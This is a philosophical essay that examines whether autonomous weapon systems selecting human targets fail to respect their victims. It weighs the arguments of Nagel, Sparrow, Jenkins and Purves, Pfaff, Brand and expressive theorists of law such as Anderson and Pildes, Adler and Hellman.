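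Philosophers have since disagreed about who loses the right to life in war. *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* distinguishes "symmetrists" such as Michael Walzer, who hold that combatants on both sides lose it, from "asymmetrists", who think it matters which side they are fighting for. The disagreement affects what an attacker has to recognise in his target, but it doesn't help tell the two strikes apart in the matched case, because a pilot looking at a figure on a screen knows no more than the commander of an AWS about whether this man is to blame for the war.

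Much of Nagel's account seems compatible with AWS. A target profile is meant to describe what makes someone a legitimate target, and a weapon that applied it accurately would attack only people who posed the right kind of threat. Nagel also suggests that an attacker should be able to justify the attack to the victim himself. A soldier with a bayonet can tell his enemy "It's either you or me", but a torturer can say nothing comparable to his prisoner. The commander of an AWS could tell the man it kills that he was fighting for the enemy and had to be stopped, and this would be as true as if the pilot said it. The requirement that the attack show an attitude to the man is harder to meet, because a machine presumably has no attitudes, so someone else must hold the required one.

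### Sparrow's first argument

Sparrow builds on Nagel's principle to explain why many people find "killer robots" disturbing even when they set aside the risk of mistakes. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. An attacker respects the humanity of the people he kills only if he stands in an interpersonal relation to them.
2. In that relation, somebody decides whether the target should live or die, and acknowledges whatever makes him a legitimate target.
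3. When an AWS selects the target, nobody makes that decision.
4. So the relation is missing, and the killing fails to respect the target's humanity.

Sparrow's argument resembles the deliberation argument, but it doesn't claim that the target has a right to a chance of mercy. For Sparrow, even applying the rule of distinction is a way of relating to someone. A soldier who asks whether a man is a civilian grants that the man might have a right not to be attacked, and so acknowledges his humanity. If a machine sorts people into the same categories without error, the result is correct, but nobody has acknowledged the humanity of the people being sorted.

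In *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (2019), C. Anthony Pfaff, a retired US Army colonel who works on military ethics at the Army War College, argues that the relation depends on whether the attacker's reasons take account of the respect owed to the target. The target need not communicate with the attacker or know that he exists. Pfaff compares an AWS to a machine that passes sentence in court. The machine might process more evidence than a human judge could, but it cannot put itself in the defendant's place and ask whether it would have done the same. A human judge can also decide during the case that something nobody had thought of is relevant, which leaves room for mercy.

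Pfaff adds that an autonomous system might learn to weigh reasons to harm someone but not reasons to refrain. That seems too strong, because a weapon that holds its fire when it detects a red cross is responding to a reason not to harm, in whatever sense it responds to reasons at all. His better point is that the designers of an AWS decide beforehand what kinds of information it will treat as relevant, or choose the training that determines this, and are not present when it encounters the target.

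### If the robot is only a tool

Sparrow himself sees a weakness in the argument. The third premise treats the robot as the killer. Unless the robot is a moral agent, we can equally well think of it as a tool that one person uses to kill another. The relation is then an interpersonal one, between the officer who authorises the launch and the people that officer intends to kill.

The officer's side of the relation may still seem weak, because she doesn't know whom she is killing, and when she launches the weapon there may not yet be any fact about whom it will kill. Sparrow tests whether this matters against weapons that armies already use. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates 1,000 kilometres away is very unlikely to know who will die there. With a mine or an improvised bomb, the victim's identity isn't even settled until someone happens to trigger it.

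| Weapon | What the user chooses | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Sniper's rifle | A particular person | Usually his name and history |
| Artillery shell or cruise missile | A location | Who will be there when it lands |
| Mine | A place and a trigger | Who will set it off, when, and whether anyone will |
| AWS | An area, a period and a target profile | Who will match the profile, where and when |

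Sparrow's distinction between a victim whose identity is unknown and one whose identity is undetermined may be less sharp than it looks. A subsonic cruise missile takes about an hour to fly 1,000 kilometres, and people can enter or leave the target building in that time. When an officer fires the missile, who will be inside may be no more determined than who will step on a mine.

The missile officer can still have reasons that concern the people she kills. Sparrow notes that she should be confident that whoever is at the location is a legitimate target. She decides about people of a certain kind in a certain place, and need not have any particular person in mind. The commander of an AWS can decide in the same way. If respect requires only this much, the second premise is satisfied. If it requires a decision about each individual, much of ordinary warfare also fails to meet the requirement.

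An artillery officer who shells a trench full of enemy soldiers has not chosen any one of them, as in Leveringhaus's example of mortar fire. Anyone who thinks that the AWS strike in the matched case wrongs its target because nobody chose him in particular has to say the same about her shelling. That view is possible, and Nagel mentions a version of it in a note. He writes that modern war may be too impersonal and too large to be an acceptable form of hostility between people, in which case his absolutism would amount in practice to pacifism. He doesn't pursue the idea, and he doubts its assumption that a technology dictates how people use it.

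Sparrow concludes that neither the officer's ignorance nor the victim's undetermined identity rules out a relation of respect. He adds that it might seem illogical to reject AWS on these grounds, since current thinking about war does not decisively rule out the other weapons.

### Jenkins and Purves on accepted weapons

Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves go further in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016). They take Sparrow to claim that AWS, unlike accepted weapons, either fail to transmit an attitude of respect or transmit one of disrespect. They call this distinction "illusory" and conclude that it cannot support a moral difference between AWS and existing ways of waging war.

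This criticism of the interpersonal argument is largely right, and Sparrow had conceded much of it. They also mean their conclusion to cover his further claim that, even if the commander does stand in a relation to the target, using AWS is disrespectful by convention. The comparison with missiles is less decisive against that claim, because two acts can involve the same knowledge and intentions and still have different conventional meanings.

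Jenkins and Purves also argue that using AWS may be compatible with respect. On an intuitive understanding of respect, sending an AWS is acceptable if sending soldiers would be permissible and the AWS would probably kill fewer civilians. This gives no reason to prefer the machine in the matched case, where the civilians are equally safe either way. It matters when the numbers differ, as with the third civilian, who would have survived if the machines had been sent. Nagel's own test makes that problem harder, because it requires a justification that we could offer to the people we harm.

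Pfaff reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He borrows the philosopher Arthur Isak Applbaum's principle that if a general rule sometimes benefits a person and never disadvantages them, those who follow it can be understood as acting for that person's sake. Pfaff argues that if AWS are more precise than soldiers and do not kill out of rage or fatigue, using them puts nobody at greater risk than before. Their use then shows respect for the people affected, even if the machine has broken the interpersonal relation.

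The condition that nobody be worse off can rule out an AWS that would kill fewer civilians overall. If soldiers would give each civilian in a town a 3% chance of being killed by mistake and an AWS would give each a 2% chance, everyone gains and the principle applies. But if the AWS is safer for most people and often mistakes farm tools for rifles, it might give farmers a 5% chance. The farmers would then be worse off, and nobody could claim to be acting for their sake. The principle is even weaker as a justification to an enemy soldier whom a human attacker might have spared. Pfaff mentions early in his essay that people can choose not to kill even when killing is permitted, but his final argument does not account for the loss of that possibility.

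Jenkins and Purves note that the soldiers who would otherwise do the killing might also gain. They cite an argument by Michael Robillard and Bradley Strawser that societies often morally exploit soldiers by passing responsibility for difficult decisions to them when they are in a poor position to refuse it. If so, requiring a human being to stand in the right relation to every target burdens that person. The burden might still be justified, and treating soldiers better could reduce it.

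Sparrow replied in *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), which defends the idea that some weapons are *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. He thinks philosophers usually defend this idea badly. They argue that certain weapons can never satisfy distinction or proportionality, but whether a weapon satisfies them depends on how an army uses it. If certain weapons never could, the existing rules would already forbid them, and a separate category of evil weapons would be redundant. Appealing to the suffering a weapon causes does not work well either, since permitted weapons also cause terrible suffering.

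If there are weapons of this kind, saving lives does not remove the wrong in using them. Sparrow grants that only the most hardline opponents of consequentialism would refuse to use such a weapon no matter how many lives were at stake, but he suggests that its use would be "a moral tragedy even if it saves lives". This fits Nagel's view that doing something terrible to a person does not become all right because circumstances force us to do it. Sparrow could therefore agree with Jenkins and Purves about what an officer should do in an extreme case while holding that she would still have done something wrong. But the comparison with missiles and mines raised the question of whether AWS are weapons of this kind, and this argument does not answer it.

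### Unease about mines

The comparison can also count against the accepted weapons. Sparrow observes that people often feel uneasy about anonymous killing at long range, and perhaps especially about landmines and improvised bombs. Pointing out what these weapons share with AWS might lower people's opinion of them without improving their opinion of AWS.

It is hard to tell what this unease is about because mines also maim civilians for years after a war ends. In a case from Sparrow's rejoinder, an army protects a fixed installation with mines in a marked area fenced off from civilians, which removes most of the danger to them. If the minefield still seems disrespectful to the enemy soldiers who might enter it, the unease may have something to do with the missing relation. Many people will probably find this minefield much less troubling, which suggests that their main concern was the civilians.

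The fenced minefield also differs from an AWS in a way that bears on Nagel's principle, because the fence and signs warn the enemy soldier what will happen if he goes further, and he can turn back. A weapon that searches an area for people who match a profile gives him no warning and no such choice. So a defender of the interpersonal argument could accept the marked minefield and still object to an AWS that searches for people. But soldiers usually get no warning of artillery fire either, so this defender would have to explain why the lack of warning is worse when a machine does the searching.

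### How much the machine decides

A more promising reply appeals to the machine's discretion. People who praise AWS for making complex decisions without human input find it harder to insist that these weapons are merely tools. Sparrow thinks that a machine, though not a moral agent, might have enough agency, or something sufficiently like it, to interfere with the "transmission" of the commander's intention.

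A missile has no discretion, so the officer who fires it makes the whole decision. A soldier has a great deal of discretion, but he can himself stand in a relation of respect to the target. The worry is that an advanced AWS might have enough discretion to separate the commander from the target without being able to take the commander's place in that relation.

This also connects with the accountability problem, which Sparrow and others call a responsibility gap. Sparrow argues that if the commander is not responsible for a death, it is implausible that she was acknowledging the humanity of the man who died. He concedes that this argument is controversial and probably requires a richer idea of autonomy than his definition of an AWS includes. He thought that some of the weapons under development seemed to have no agency at all, and that these arguably did transmit their users' intentions.

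Whether the objection applies may depend on what the machine has discretion over. Suppose a commander sets a weapon to attack anyone who carries a rifle and crosses a certain line. The weapon applies her reason for attacking, and she can state that reason in advance. Suppose instead that the weapon has learned from thousands of examples to pick out "hostile" people by patterns of movement that nobody can put into words. If the system is accurate, she can still say that the man it attacked was an enemy combatant, but she cannot say what about him led to the attack. Nagel requires the attacker to justify hostility by something about the person, so the second weapon fits his account less well. The objection would then apply only to some AWS, and not to simple ones such as mines.

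### Acting for the right reasons

Jenkins and Purves proposed their own objection to AWS in a 2015 paper with Strawser, before they criticised Sparrow's. They argued that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a list of rules a machine could follow. Even if it could, they argued, a machine would not act for the right reasons, because it would not act for reasons at all. In *Robot warfare*, Madock (2024) sets out the two cases on which they base the second claim.

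Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a racist soldier who fights in a just war and obeys all the rules, but kills enemy soldiers because he hates their race. They think it would be wrong to send him, although everyone he kills is a legitimate target. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier who feels no hatred but is unmoved by killing people and, in their view, has no morally relevant reason for doing it. If it is wrong to send him too, they argue, it is wrong to send an autonomous weapon, which has no reasons either.

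Nagel's account explains the first case rather well. Hostility should be aimed at what makes a person a proper target, and the racist aims his at something else. The second case is harder to interpret. We might object to sending a sociopath because we doubt that he would keep obeying the rules, and that doubt is hard to set aside even when we are told to assume that he would. He also ought to care about what he is doing and doesn't, whereas we wouldn't call a machine callous for lacking a feeling it could never have.

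The tool reply applies here too. A missile's guidance system has no reasons for where it steers, but nobody objects to missiles on that ground, because the officer has reasons for firing. To distinguish an AWS from a missile, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser must assume that the machine's selection of a target is a decision that requires its own reasons. A very similar assumption weakened Sparrow's argument.

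In their reply to Sparrow, Jenkins and Purves say that whether machines understand morality has become moot, because systems such as the Go-playing AlphaGo had already outperformed people without anyone needing to settle what the systems understood. This is compatible with their earlier objection, because a machine could be better than soldiers at sparing civilians and still have no reasons for sparing them. But it also shows that the lack of reasons need not matter much to the people in the line of fire.

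Madock thinks the respect and reasons objections must both be mistaken. He imagines an ideal war in which AWS fight only each other, in a zone without civilians, and both sides accept the result. He argues that this war must be permissible because nobody dies, yet the objections would forbid it because the machines cannot respect their fellow combatants or act for the right reasons. This argument fails against Sparrow, whose objection is about respect for the humanity of the people an AWS attacks, since no people are attacked in this war. The case is a bigger problem for an objection based on the machine's lack of reasons, unless that objection also applies only to decisions about human lives.

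### Reciprocity between combatants

All these arguments concern the attacker's attitude to the target. Brand (2023), in *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*, thinks this attitude is only half of the relation. He also objects that Asaro and Sparrow rely on what machines currently lack, and a more advanced machine might recognise the value of a human life. He wants an argument for a ban that no technical progress could undermine.

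Brand draws on the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard's view that a moral duty has authority over everyone, whatever their role. A civilian can demand that a soldier not target her, but she must accept that he could make the same demand of her if they changed places. Brand infers that both parties to a duty must be the kind of beings that could change places. A machine does not face death as a human being does, so it can never be in the human's position, however intelligent it becomes. He concludes that AWS and human beings cannot share the duties that govern conduct in war.

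The argument avoids predictions about technology, but it assumes that the machine is one of the parties to the relation. If the commander is the one who kills, the parties are the commander and the target. Both are mortal, and either could have been born on the other side. Shooting someone is not a failure of reciprocity just because the rifle cannot change places with anyone. So Brand needs a reason to treat the AWS as a combatant.

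Brand answers the objection that his view would also forbid cruise missiles and long-range artillery. Jenkins and Purves argue that a return to close combat would make war much deadlier. Brand cites a study that attributes the lower death tolls of recent wars mainly to smaller-scale fighting and better medical care, not to long-range weapons, so he thinks that banning more weapons would not lead to the much deadlier wars that Jenkins and Purves predict. He also argues that most unlawful deaths result from military strategy, not from rogue soldiers, and that armies could save many civilians by changing their strategy. These points are useful for judging how much harm a wider ban would do, but in making them Brand concedes that the reciprocity argument may not single out AWS.

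Some people understand reciprocity as mutual risk. Rebera and Wood, in *Virtues and Rules in War* (2025), describe a contentious but still widely held view that combatants may harm each other because each side exposes the other to danger. On this view, the moral balance is lost when one side can kill without exposing itself. This explains why a commander at a safe distance seems to have a different relation to her target than a soldier in a trench does. However, like Ulgen's complaint about unequal danger, the view applies to remotely piloted drones as much as to AWS, as Rebera and Wood make clear.

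### From single weapons to whole operations

Sparrow returns to the subject in *Robots and Respect Revisited: From Autonomous Weapon Systems to Autonomous Military Operations*. The shift from weapon systems to military operations matters for the interpersonal argument because the tool reply works only if some person has made a decision that is recognisably about the people who die.

An officer who has watched a trench all morning and sends an AWS against it for ten minutes has made such a decision, and is in much the same position as the artillery officer. Suppose instead that a general approves an order to retake a valley, and software chooses the objectives, divides the valley into search areas, writes the target profiles and launches the drones. The general intends to win the battle and knows that enemy soldiers will die, but he has not considered any particular group of them or why attacking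 that group would be justified. This looks more like what Nagel calls a bureaucratic operation.

Generals have always given orders of this kind, but in a human army other people fill in the details. A captain decides which farmhouse to attack and a gunner decides when to fire, so somebody in the chain has the enemy soldiers in mind. Automating the whole chain removes these people as well as the pilot. The interpersonal argument is therefore strongest against operations in which nobody has thought about the targets, even as a group. It is much weaker against the AWS in the matched case, whose commander chose the area and knew what kind of person the weapon would attack there.

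## How an act can express disrespect

The commander in the matched case may have thought carefully about the people her weapon will attack and may feel no contempt for them. She could still be treating them with contempt, because people sometimes insult others without meaning to. For example, a white guest arriving at a hotel might hand his car keys to a black man standing by the entrance, assuming he is a valet and not noticing his business suit and briefcase. The guest can sincerely say he intended no offence, but he has still insulted the man.

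In *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the law professor Richard Pildes argue that whether an action is morally right depends on whether it expresses appropriate attitudes towards people. They apply this test to governments as well as individuals. An expressive objection to autonomous weapons needs a theory of this kind, or it will be hard to tell apart from a report that the weapons make people uneasy.

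Philosophers also use the word "expressivism" for an unrelated metaethical theory about moral language, which holds that someone who calls stealing wrong is voicing disapproval and not reporting a fact. Blackburn (2001), in *Group Minds and Expressive Harm*, notes that he holds this view in ethics but that the expressive theories of law are about something else. Anderson and Pildes's theory is about which actions are wrong, so someone could accept it and still believe that moral judgements state facts.

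### Acting on the wrong reasons

Anderson and Pildes define expressing a state of mind as manifesting it in speech, action or some other form. A sneer, for example, can express contempt. An attitude towards a person is a set of dispositions to notice things about them, to have certain emotions, and to deliberate and act in certain ways. A loving parent who sees her toddler poke a key into an electrical socket is alarmed and treats the danger as an urgent reason to act. People therefore express an attitude by acting on the reasons it gives them. A father who never treats his daughter's interests as a reason to help her doesn't love her.

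The theory evaluates the connection between what people do and why they do it. Anderson and Pildes compare three decisions:

- staying away from your mother in hospital so that she doesn't catch your illness;
- staying away from her to spare yourself unpleasantness;
- not watching television to spare yourself unpleasantness.

It is callous to treat your own comfort as a good enough reason not to visit your mother in the hospital, even though staying away from a hospital and avoiding unpleasantness are not wrong in general.

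On this theory, respect is a constraint on how we pursue our goals, not a further goal. Anderson and Pildes compare it to grammar, whose rules govern how we speak but don't require us to produce as many grammatical sentences as possible. Consequences still matter, because disregarding what happens to people is one way of failing to care about them. A commander who rejected a safer weapon as a gesture of respect, without considering the civilians it would save, would be misapplying the theory.

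A person suffers an "expressive harm" when others treat her according to principles that express negative or inappropriate attitudes towards her. Suppose your neighbours casually toss beer bottles onto your lawn. You have to look at the litter and pick it up, and you also suffer from their disregard for your interests. If the wind had blown the same bottles out of their bin, you would have the same litter but no expressive harm. The matched case is similar, because the missile does the same damage in both strikes and the supposed wrong is something other than that damage.

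Anderson and Pildes think we can't add expressive harms to other harms on a single scale and then minimise the total. They think we should first make sure we are acting on the right attitudes, then use those attitudes to decide which consequences to pursue. This is plausible for litter, but it is less helpful when soldiers would wrongly kill three civilians and machines would wrongly kill two. Respect for the third civilian also seems to be one of the right attitudes, and we can't tell from the theory what to do when respect for him and respect for enemy soldiers require different weapons.

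### Who decides what an act means

Anderson and Pildes hold people accountable for the public meaning of their actions, and the person acting is not the final authority on that meaning. Teenagers who honk a car horn late at night may only want to get a friend's attention, but they express a lack of consideration for the neighbours. A visitor from another culture may express disrespect by failing to shake someone's hand, without knowing it.

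The reaction of the person affected doesn't settle whether an act expresses disrespect either. In *City of Memphis v. Greene* (1981), black residents challenged a traffic barrier that kept mainly black drivers out of an all-white enclave. They testified that the barrier humiliated them, but the US Supreme Court found no discriminatory purpose. Anderson and Pildes don't say whether the Court was right, but they accept that the reactions of the people affected are only part of the evidence.

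A whole society can be wrong about what its practices mean. Not long ago, most Americans thought a man could respectfully compliment his female colleagues on their looks. Feminists argued that this treated the women as decoration. They could point out that men did not comment on each other's looks at work, and that employers had long kept women out of responsible jobs. On Anderson and Pildes's account, the meaning of an act depends on how it fits with a community's other practices, its history and its shared meanings. People need not recognise this meaning yet, but they must be able to if they examine their practices closely enough.

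So neither an army's denial that it feels contempt nor its critics' reports that they are offended is enough to settle whether an expressive objection succeeds. To establish the objection, critics need to do what the feminists did and find existing practices that the use of AWS contradicts. Sparrow tries to do this with his argument from convention.

Armies and governments are groups, so it also matters how a group can have an attitude. Anderson and Pildes borrow an answer from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. Neighbours who each shovel snow from the same street are clearing it together only if they have committed themselves to one another. Without that commitment, even if they coordinate, any of them could stop without letting the others down. Similarly, a group has an attitude if and only if its members are jointly committed to expressing it as a body. A residents' association can therefore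 be friendly to a man even if every member privately dislikes him.

Blackburn finds a contradiction here. Members of a group make a joint commitment openly, so they all know about it. A group therefore can't have an attitude it is unaware of, yet Anderson and Pildes also claim that a group can express contempt without realising it. This is a serious problem for applying their account to weapons, because an army that adopts AWS will openly commit itself to speed or to protecting its own troops, and almost certainly not to contempt for the enemy.

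One answer is that an act can express an attitude nobody holds. Blackburn suggests that people can express an attitude they lack by acting in a way that would normally indicate it. Anderson and Pildes themselves imagine lawmakers who feel no contempt for black people but deny them the vote to please white constituents. The law still expresses contempt, much as musicians can play sad music without being sad.

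*The Power of Expressive Theories of Law* (Strudler 2001) also quotes Blackburn's test for the noisy teenagers. On this test, their noise is a sure sign of disrespect because they could not have made it if they had respected the neighbours. Using an AWS doesn't obviously meet this test. A commander who respected enemy soldiers might still use one because it was the weapon least likely to hit a nearby school.

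### Evidence, message and treatment

The word "expresses" has so far covered several different things. Part of the difference comes from two kinds of meaning that the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished in 1957. Smoke means fire because fire causes smoke. This is natural meaning, and if there is no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. A red flag on a beach means danger only because people use it as a signal, and they could agree to use a different one. This is non-natural meaning, and the flag means danger even if somebody raises it by mistake on a calm day. Jonker (2019), in *The Meaning of a Market and the Meaning of “Meaning”*, uses this difference against critics of markets.

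An act can express disrespect in at least three senses:

- **Evidence.** The act indicates that the agent has a disrespectful attitude, as smoke indicates fire. A shoplifter's furtive glances reveal her intention to steal, though she would rather they didn't.
- **Message.** The agent uses the act to tell somebody about the attitude. If your neighbours dump their bottles on your lawn conspicuously, as a declaration of enmity, they want you to recognise their hostility and to see that they want you to recognise it.
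- **Treatment.** The act is itself a way of treating someone as inferior, whatever the agent feels and whether or not anyone receives a message. A law that makes black passengers sit at the back of the bus is an example.

Like the flag, the way people are treated gets its meaning from social conventions. Sitting at the back of a bus, for example, is not demeaning in itself. But treatment can express disrespect without an audience.

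Suppose the council of a segregated town orders a "Whites only" sign for the gate of a public park. Brambles cover the gate, so nobody ever reads the sign. If the councillors ordered it because they despise black residents, the sign is evidence of their contempt, and a historian could use it as evidence decades later. Blackburn points out that you can send a message as you send a parcel, whether or not it arrives, so in that sense the councillors may have sent a message, though the residents have not received one.

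It is harder to say whether the sign demeans the residents. If the council has also passed a rule excluding them from the park, the rule gives them a lower standing even if they never hear of it. A sign with no rule behind it is a less clear case, though one can reasonably say that the council has officially marked them as unfit to enter and that this is something it has done to them. Changing the details separates the three senses further:

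| Case | Evidence of contempt | Message received | Demeaning treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The councillors despise black residents, but nobody reads the sign | Yes | No | Arguably |
| The councillors feel no contempt and only want white votes, and residents read the sign | Not of their own contempt | Yes | Yes |
| A film crew puts up an identical sign as a prop, and a passer-by believes it | No | Only by mistake | No |
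| A councillor writes racist remarks in a private diary and does nothing else | Yes | No | No |

The same distinctions apply to an AWS. Using one may be evidence that a commander doesn't care whom she kills, but the evidence is weak, because she may have chosen it to protect civilians. And if the wrong lies in her indifference, an equally indifferent pilot commits it too. An army could also use AWS to send a message, for instance by announcing that its enemies are not worth a soldier's time, but it sends no such message if it says nothing or keeps the weapon secret.

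An in-principle objection therefore has to rely mainly on treatment. If selecting people by machine is demeaning treatment, it can demean the man whom a secret AWS kills even though nobody outside the army learns of it, just as the council's rule can demean residents who never hear of it.

### Adler's sceptical case

In a 2000 article also called *Expressive theories of law*, Matthew Adler argues that the meaning of what officials do has no bearing on whether it is right. He rejects the view that government actions matter morally because they have meaning in the way that language does, as opposed to the way that dark clouds mean rain.

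Koppelman (2001), in *On the Moral Foundations of Legal Expressivism*, describes Adler's main argument as a process of elimination. Adler starts with a simple moral theory on which only the satisfaction of preferences matters. He then adds other considerations that people plausibly care about, including other kinds of good consequences, moral prohibitions and political principles, but never needs to add meaning as a separate consideration. Anderson and Pildes note one exception, the prohibition on lying, which concerns what people communicate.

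Adler says much the same about laws that stigmatise a group. The moral harm of such a law lies in its effects on people's self-respect, social status or access to important goods, and these effects depend on the circumstances, such as whether voters pay any attention to what officials tell them. Adler allows that judges may still have good reason to look at what a law expresses, because its meaning can be a convenient proxy for harms that courts find hard to measure.

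A sceptic about the expressive objection to AWS could argue in the same way. If the weapons humiliate the people living under them or make soldiers careless about killing, we should count those effects. If a commander despises her enemies, we can criticise her for that. Once we have done both, it isn't clear what the meaning of the strike adds.

Anderson and Pildes answer that Adler confuses expression with communication. If a judge tells a vicious criminal that the state condemns his crime and then releases him without punishment, the public will rightly doubt that the judge meant it, because some attitudes require deeds as well as words. Anderson and Pildes add that Adler looked for expressive principles in the wrong place. These principles govern how we take other considerations into account, so they won't appear on a list of those considerations, just as multiplication doesn't appear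 on a list of the kinds of number.

They also think that communication can constitute a relationship as well as cause one. Once everybody in a society understands that segregation laws express contempt for black people, those laws make black people a stigmatised caste. Part of being in such a caste is that everybody, including people who reject the contempt, understands the laws this way.

In his reply, *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism*, Adler largely agrees that the two sides have been arguing about different things. He had criticised only theories based on linguistic meaning, and he neither attacks nor endorses theories about attitudes that actions express in other ways. His argument therefore counts against objections to the message an AWS sends, but not against objections to the attitude behind the weapon or the treatment it involves.

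But if expressivism is like multiplication, it can't show by itself that letting a machine select human targets is disrespectful. Multiplication gives no result until we supply the numbers, and Anderson and Pildes accept that expressivism likewise takes its content from other values, such as equal respect for citizens. Critics of AWS therefore still need an independent account of what respect requires of someone who kills in war. Both the dignity arguments and the argument from personal relations had difficulty providing one that condemns the AWS in the matched case but not the pilot.

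### Insults that do no damage

Koppelman tries to show that insults can be wrong even when they have no bad effects. He imagines a racist and antisemitic king, Rex III, who stamps the papers of his black and Jewish subjects in large red letters and fines them for walking in the parks. Everyone else thinks the king is an idiot, a private fund repays the fines, and nobody's self-esteem or social standing suffers. If only effects matter, these subjects have nothing to complain about, which is hard to believe.

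Koppelman also retells a story that the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall liked to tell. Some tourists walked into the justices' private lift by mistake, saw a lone black man there and asked him for the first floor. Marshall played along and pretended to operate the lift. He seems to have enjoyed the incident and every retelling of it. Yet the tourists had insulted him, and they had good reason to be embarrassed when they found out who he was.

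Koppelman explains this by saying that people need and deserve recognition from others. He finds this idea in Rousseau and Hegel, and says that Adler omits it from his survey of moral considerations. One could object that failing to satisfy a need is just another bad consequence. Koppelman replies that the wrong to Marshall was complete before any consequences followed. He adds that the insult is worse when it comes from the state, because on these theories the state exists partly to guarantee its members recognition. He describes these theories without defending them, which leaves his case against Adler incomplete.

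Only part of this explanation applies to war. Rex's subjects can object that their own government has broken the terms on which it rules them, but an enemy soldier has no such objection to the army attacking him. He has to rely on the more general claim that people owe each other recognition simply as human beings. That claim is plausible, though the examples of Rex and Marshall support it only where the insult is already obvious. Most people see at once what is wrong with stamping "JEW" on someone's papers, but they disagree about whether an AWS insults anyone.

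Strudler defends expressive theories more aggressively. He imagines a judge who thinks that striking down a segregation law now would cause unrest and lead to more wrongful stigma later. Strudler thinks the judge fails to show equal respect for the law's victims simply by weighing their stigma against the stigma others might suffer in future. This seems too strong. A judge who worries about a violent backlash may make the wrong decision, but considering the danger need not express contempt for anyone. Otherwise, a commander would insult enemy soldiers merely by asking whether an AWS would save civilians.

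### Demeaning people and acting wrongly

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman also thinks the meaning of an act matters, but according to Koppelman she complained that Anderson and Pildes had mostly explained their theory without justifying it. *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (Hellman 2008) offers a more specific theory. We constantly distinguish between people by their traits. States refuse to license drivers under 16, and some once made black passengers sit at the back of the bus. Hellman argues that such distinctions are wrong when they demean any of the people affected. She thinks prejudice, stereotyping and departures from merit don't adequately explain which distinctions are wrong.

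In Deborah Hellman's account, to demean someone is to treat them as having less moral worth than others. Whether an act demeans depends on its social meaning and on the power of the person doing it, not on that person's intentions or the victim's feelings. This explains why showing that an autonomous weapon system sorts people into categories isn't enough to show that it demeans them, since a driving-licence office also sorts people.

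Hellman's theory would apply most directly to an army that used AWS against one people but only human pilots against another, because that policy would rank one people below the other. An army that used AWS against all its enemies would not make this distinction. It would still distinguish enemy soldiers from its own, but so does every army at war. To apply the theory to such an army, a critic would have to show that machine selection ranks enemy soldiers below other people in a way that ordinary killing in war does not.

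The philosopher T. M. Scanlon raises a different problem in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He separates the permissibility of an action from its meaning, which is roughly the significance for people of the agent's willingness to act for the reasons he did. Suppose a man has a contagious illness and stays away from his mother in hospital, but only because he finds hospitals unpleasant. She has reason to be hurt if she finds out why. Yet he ought to stay away, because a visit would endanger her. Anderson and Pildes similarly say in a note that the wrongness of acting callously towards your mother doesn't mean that you ought to visit her.

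Scanlon thinks that an agent's reasons usually affect the meaning of an action without making it impermissible, although he allows exceptions, including some cases of racial discrimination. His distinction suggests a modest version of the expressive objection, in which using an AWS might reveal something bad about an army and give everyone, including the enemy, reason to think less of it, even though the strike is permissible. An argument for prohibiting the weapons has to show that using them resembles the discriminatory laws, where the meaning is part of what makes the act wrong, rather than the case of the son who stays at home for a selfish reason.

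### What an objection to a weapon has to establish

An expressive objection to AWS therefore has to meet three conditions:

1. **Someone must bear the attitude.** The machine presumably has no attitudes, so the objection has to identify a commander, an army or a government that holds the attitude or is answerable for expressing it.
2. **Something must fix the meaning.** The objection has to explain why using an AWS expresses disrespect and not, say, concern for civilians, and the explanation can't consist only of the user's intentions or the critic's reaction.
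3. **The meaning must count apart from its effects.** The objection has to give a reason why expressing this attitude makes the strike wrong even if it humiliates nobody and leads to no further deaths.

Meeting one of these conditions can make another harder to meet. A critic who bases the objection on a particular commander's feelings can easily say who holds the disrespectful attitude, but the objection then doesn't apply to commanders who feel differently. An objection based on public meaning can cover every commander, but it depends on social conventions, so an army can ask why it should give up a weapon that saves lives when people could change the convention instead.

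Combatants' liability to attack doesn't rule out meeting the third condition. Suppose that a state may justly execute a prisoner, and that his guards mock him after he has lost consciousness. He never hears them and will die in any case, but many people would say that the guards wrong him. If they are right, someone whom others may kill can still have a claim not to be treated with contempt. Mockery is clearly contemptuous, but critics of AWS still have to show that letting a machine select a man is contemptuous.

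## The argument that killing by robot breaks shared conventions of respect

Sparrow has a second argument that letting a machine select whom to kill is contemptuous. He argues that such killing is disrespectful because people share an understanding that it is. This argument applies even if the AWS is only a tool, not the killer, and its commander has thought carefully about the people it will attack.

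Sacking someone by text message is an everyday example of this kind of disrespect. The employee gets the same news he would have heard in a meeting, and his manager may have sent the text only because it was quick. Many people would still say she had treated him badly, because they think an employee should hear such news in person.

### The steps of the argument

The argument from convention goes roughly like this:

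1. Even in war, an attacker must treat her enemies in a way that is compatible with respect for their humanity.
2. Shared social understandings partly determine which treatment counts as respectful.
3. On the understandings people share today, sending a robot to kill a human being treats him like vermin.
4. So a commander who uses an AWS against people treats them with disrespect, whatever she feels about them.

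The first step comes from Nagel, who also allowed for the second in a note. Sparrow argues that what counts as treating a prisoner humanely or desecrating a corpse depends partly on what people at the time think. He infers that some restrictions on how armies treat their enemies have moral force simply because they are widely shared.

His first argument was open to the objection that the commander herself might stand in a relation to the people she kills. In his second argument, he accepts that she does and claims that the relation is disrespectful.

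This also gives Sparrow an answer to defenders of AWS who say that the machine makes no difference to the victim. The same Hellfire missile could come from an AWS, a remotely piloted Predator drone or a crewed Apache helicopter, and the man it hit would die in the same way. The military calls the aircraft a platform and only the missile a weapon. Sparrow replies that an officer who launches an AWS is using the whole system to kill, not just the Hellfire, so we should ask whether using that system is respectful. This seems right, since the text message and the meeting also deliver the same news but differ in how respectful they are. The fact that the missiles are identical therefore doesn't refute him.

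### The comparison with vermin

People have had little time to develop conventions about autonomous weapons, so a critic has to connect them to practices that people already understand, as the comparison with vermin does. People rarely decide whether to kill each individual rat. They lay poison or set traps, which kill whichever rat comes along, and they don't give rats a chance to surrender. Similarly, a commander who activates an AWS over an area starts something that will kill whoever fits a description.

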